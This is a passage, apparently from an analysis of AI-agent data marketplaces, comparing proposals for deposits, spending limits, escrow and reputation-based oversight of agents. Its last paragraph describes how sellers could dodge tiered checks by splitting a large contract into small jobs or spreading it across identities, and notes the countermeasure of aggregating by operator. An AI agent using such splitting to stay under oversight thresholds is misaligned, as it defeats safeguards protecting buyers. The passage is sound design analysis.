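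The fee calculation supports this approach but suggests changing it for small payments. Hu and Rong would ask for a deposit even on these, but on a 5-cent purchase, handling the deposit could cost more than the data. A spending limit is cheaper. The buyer pays through x402, accepts that it will sometimes lose 5 cents, and stops buying from sellers that deliver poorly. For the 200-dollar file, escrow with automatic tests and a human check of a sample costs less than a tenth of the joint gain.

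The two proposals use reputation differently. Tomašev and colleagues would relax oversight of agents with excellent records, while Hu and Rong would use records to rank sellers and decide how often to check them, but never to waive the basic safeguards. The stricter policy is safer with thin-margin intermediaries, which may be tempted to exploit a good reputation, but it costs more on every honest deal. Neither proposal includes an experiment comparing the two policies.

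Any system of levels also gives sellers a reason to stay just below a threshold. A seller could split a $10,000 contract into 50 jobs of $200, or spread it over several identities, and face only light checks on each. To prevent this, a marketplace would have to add up the value of all an operator's outstanding jobs, which it can do only if it knows which agents belong to that operator.
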